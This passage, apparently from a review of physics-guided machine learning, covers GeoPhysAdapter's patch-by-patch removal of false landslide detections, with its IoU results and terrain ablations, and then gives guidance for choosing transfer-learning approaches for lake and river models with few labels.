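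Most of this false area was in separate patches, typically about 200 m across, that contained almost no real landslide. GeoPhysAdapter therefore keeps or deletes each patch as a whole. Deleting a patch raises the IoU only if its ratio of true to false pixels is below the current IoU. If the IoU is 0.218, a 100-pixel patch with 15 true pixels should be deleted, because 15/85 is about 0.18, but one with 20 should be kept, because 20/80 is 0.25.

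The true share is unknown at a new event, so a set of decision trees trained on other events estimates it from the terrain, the patch's position relative to streams, changes in the images, and the image model's confidence. A patch on a valley floor, for instance, could be a gravel bar that looks like a landslide scar.

This step removed 44% of the false landslide area and 10% of the true area, and raised the IoU from 0.218 to 0.249. Using terrain to adjust individual pixels raised the IoU only to 0.225. GeoPhysAdapter can't add landslides that the image model missed, and that model missed more landslide area than it mapped correctly.

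Liu and colleagues tested whether the terrain mattered by giving the trees the wrong terrain. The IoU gain was 0.031 with the correct terrain, 0.015 with terrain shifted by 320 m and 0.008 with terrain from a different event. They then fixed all the settings, trained on 26 events and tested on the other 29. The gain was 0.027 with the correct terrain and 0.014 with another event's. In that stricter test, about half the gain came from the patch-by-patch review rather than the local terrain.

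The soil and rainfall data did not improve the maps for unseen events. Soil maps helped slightly within the main dataset but not on 92 independent events. Rainfall indicated when landslides were likely, but each value covers an area about 5 km across and cannot show which slope failed. The overall gain depends on a few large events. Averaged over events, the IoU rose by 0.011, with an uncertainty range from −0.005 to 0.028, so the maps may not have improved for a typical event.

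### Choosing an approach

The choice depends on how many labels the target region has, how similar the other labelled regions are to it, and how good the physical model is. The recommendations in this table are starting points, and most rest on little evidence.

| Situation | What to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, but similar labelled sites | Borrow models from several of the most similar sites and average them | Single study: 305 lakes in one part of the US |
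| No labels and no similar sites | A hybrid model, or the physical model alone | Several river studies, mostly from one research group |
| Tens to hundreds of labels, and a reasonable simulator | Pretrain on simulations, then fine-tune with a penalty | Detailed results from one lake, with support from 68 |
| Tens to hundreds of labels, and no simulator | Pretrain on similar regions, then fine-tune | Single study for the choice of similar basins: five gauges on one river |
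| Thousands of varied labels | A plain network, with physics as a small extra | Single study: one lake |

The number of independent labels matters more than the total, because clustered labels add less information. On Lake Mendota, pretraining made a large difference with up to about 160 measurements but only a small one with about 1,600 or more. These figures come from a single lake, so a modeller should find where the benefit shrinks in their own case by hiding labels in a well-measured region.

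Similarity between regions is best judged by what drives the process being modelled. Depth was the best guide for lakes, while Ahouandjinou and colleagues used rainfall and its seasonality for rivers. A modeller can test a measure of similarity without labels in the target region by treating each labelled region as the target in turn, as Willard and colleagues did, and checking whether the most similar regions give the best predictions. If no labelled region is close, the untuned results from the Ouémé are a reason not to rely on distant ones.

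It helps to test a simulator on held-out regions before pretraining a network on its output. If the simulator predicts those regions better than a plain network does, its simulations are probably worth using. If it does badly, the Mendota results suggest that pretraining can still help a little when the target region has real labels to correct the simulator's errors. Without such labels, the network will reproduce those errors. A constraint is then safer, because a modeller who knows what enters and leaves the system can impose conservation of mass or energy without trusting the simulator's other assumptions.
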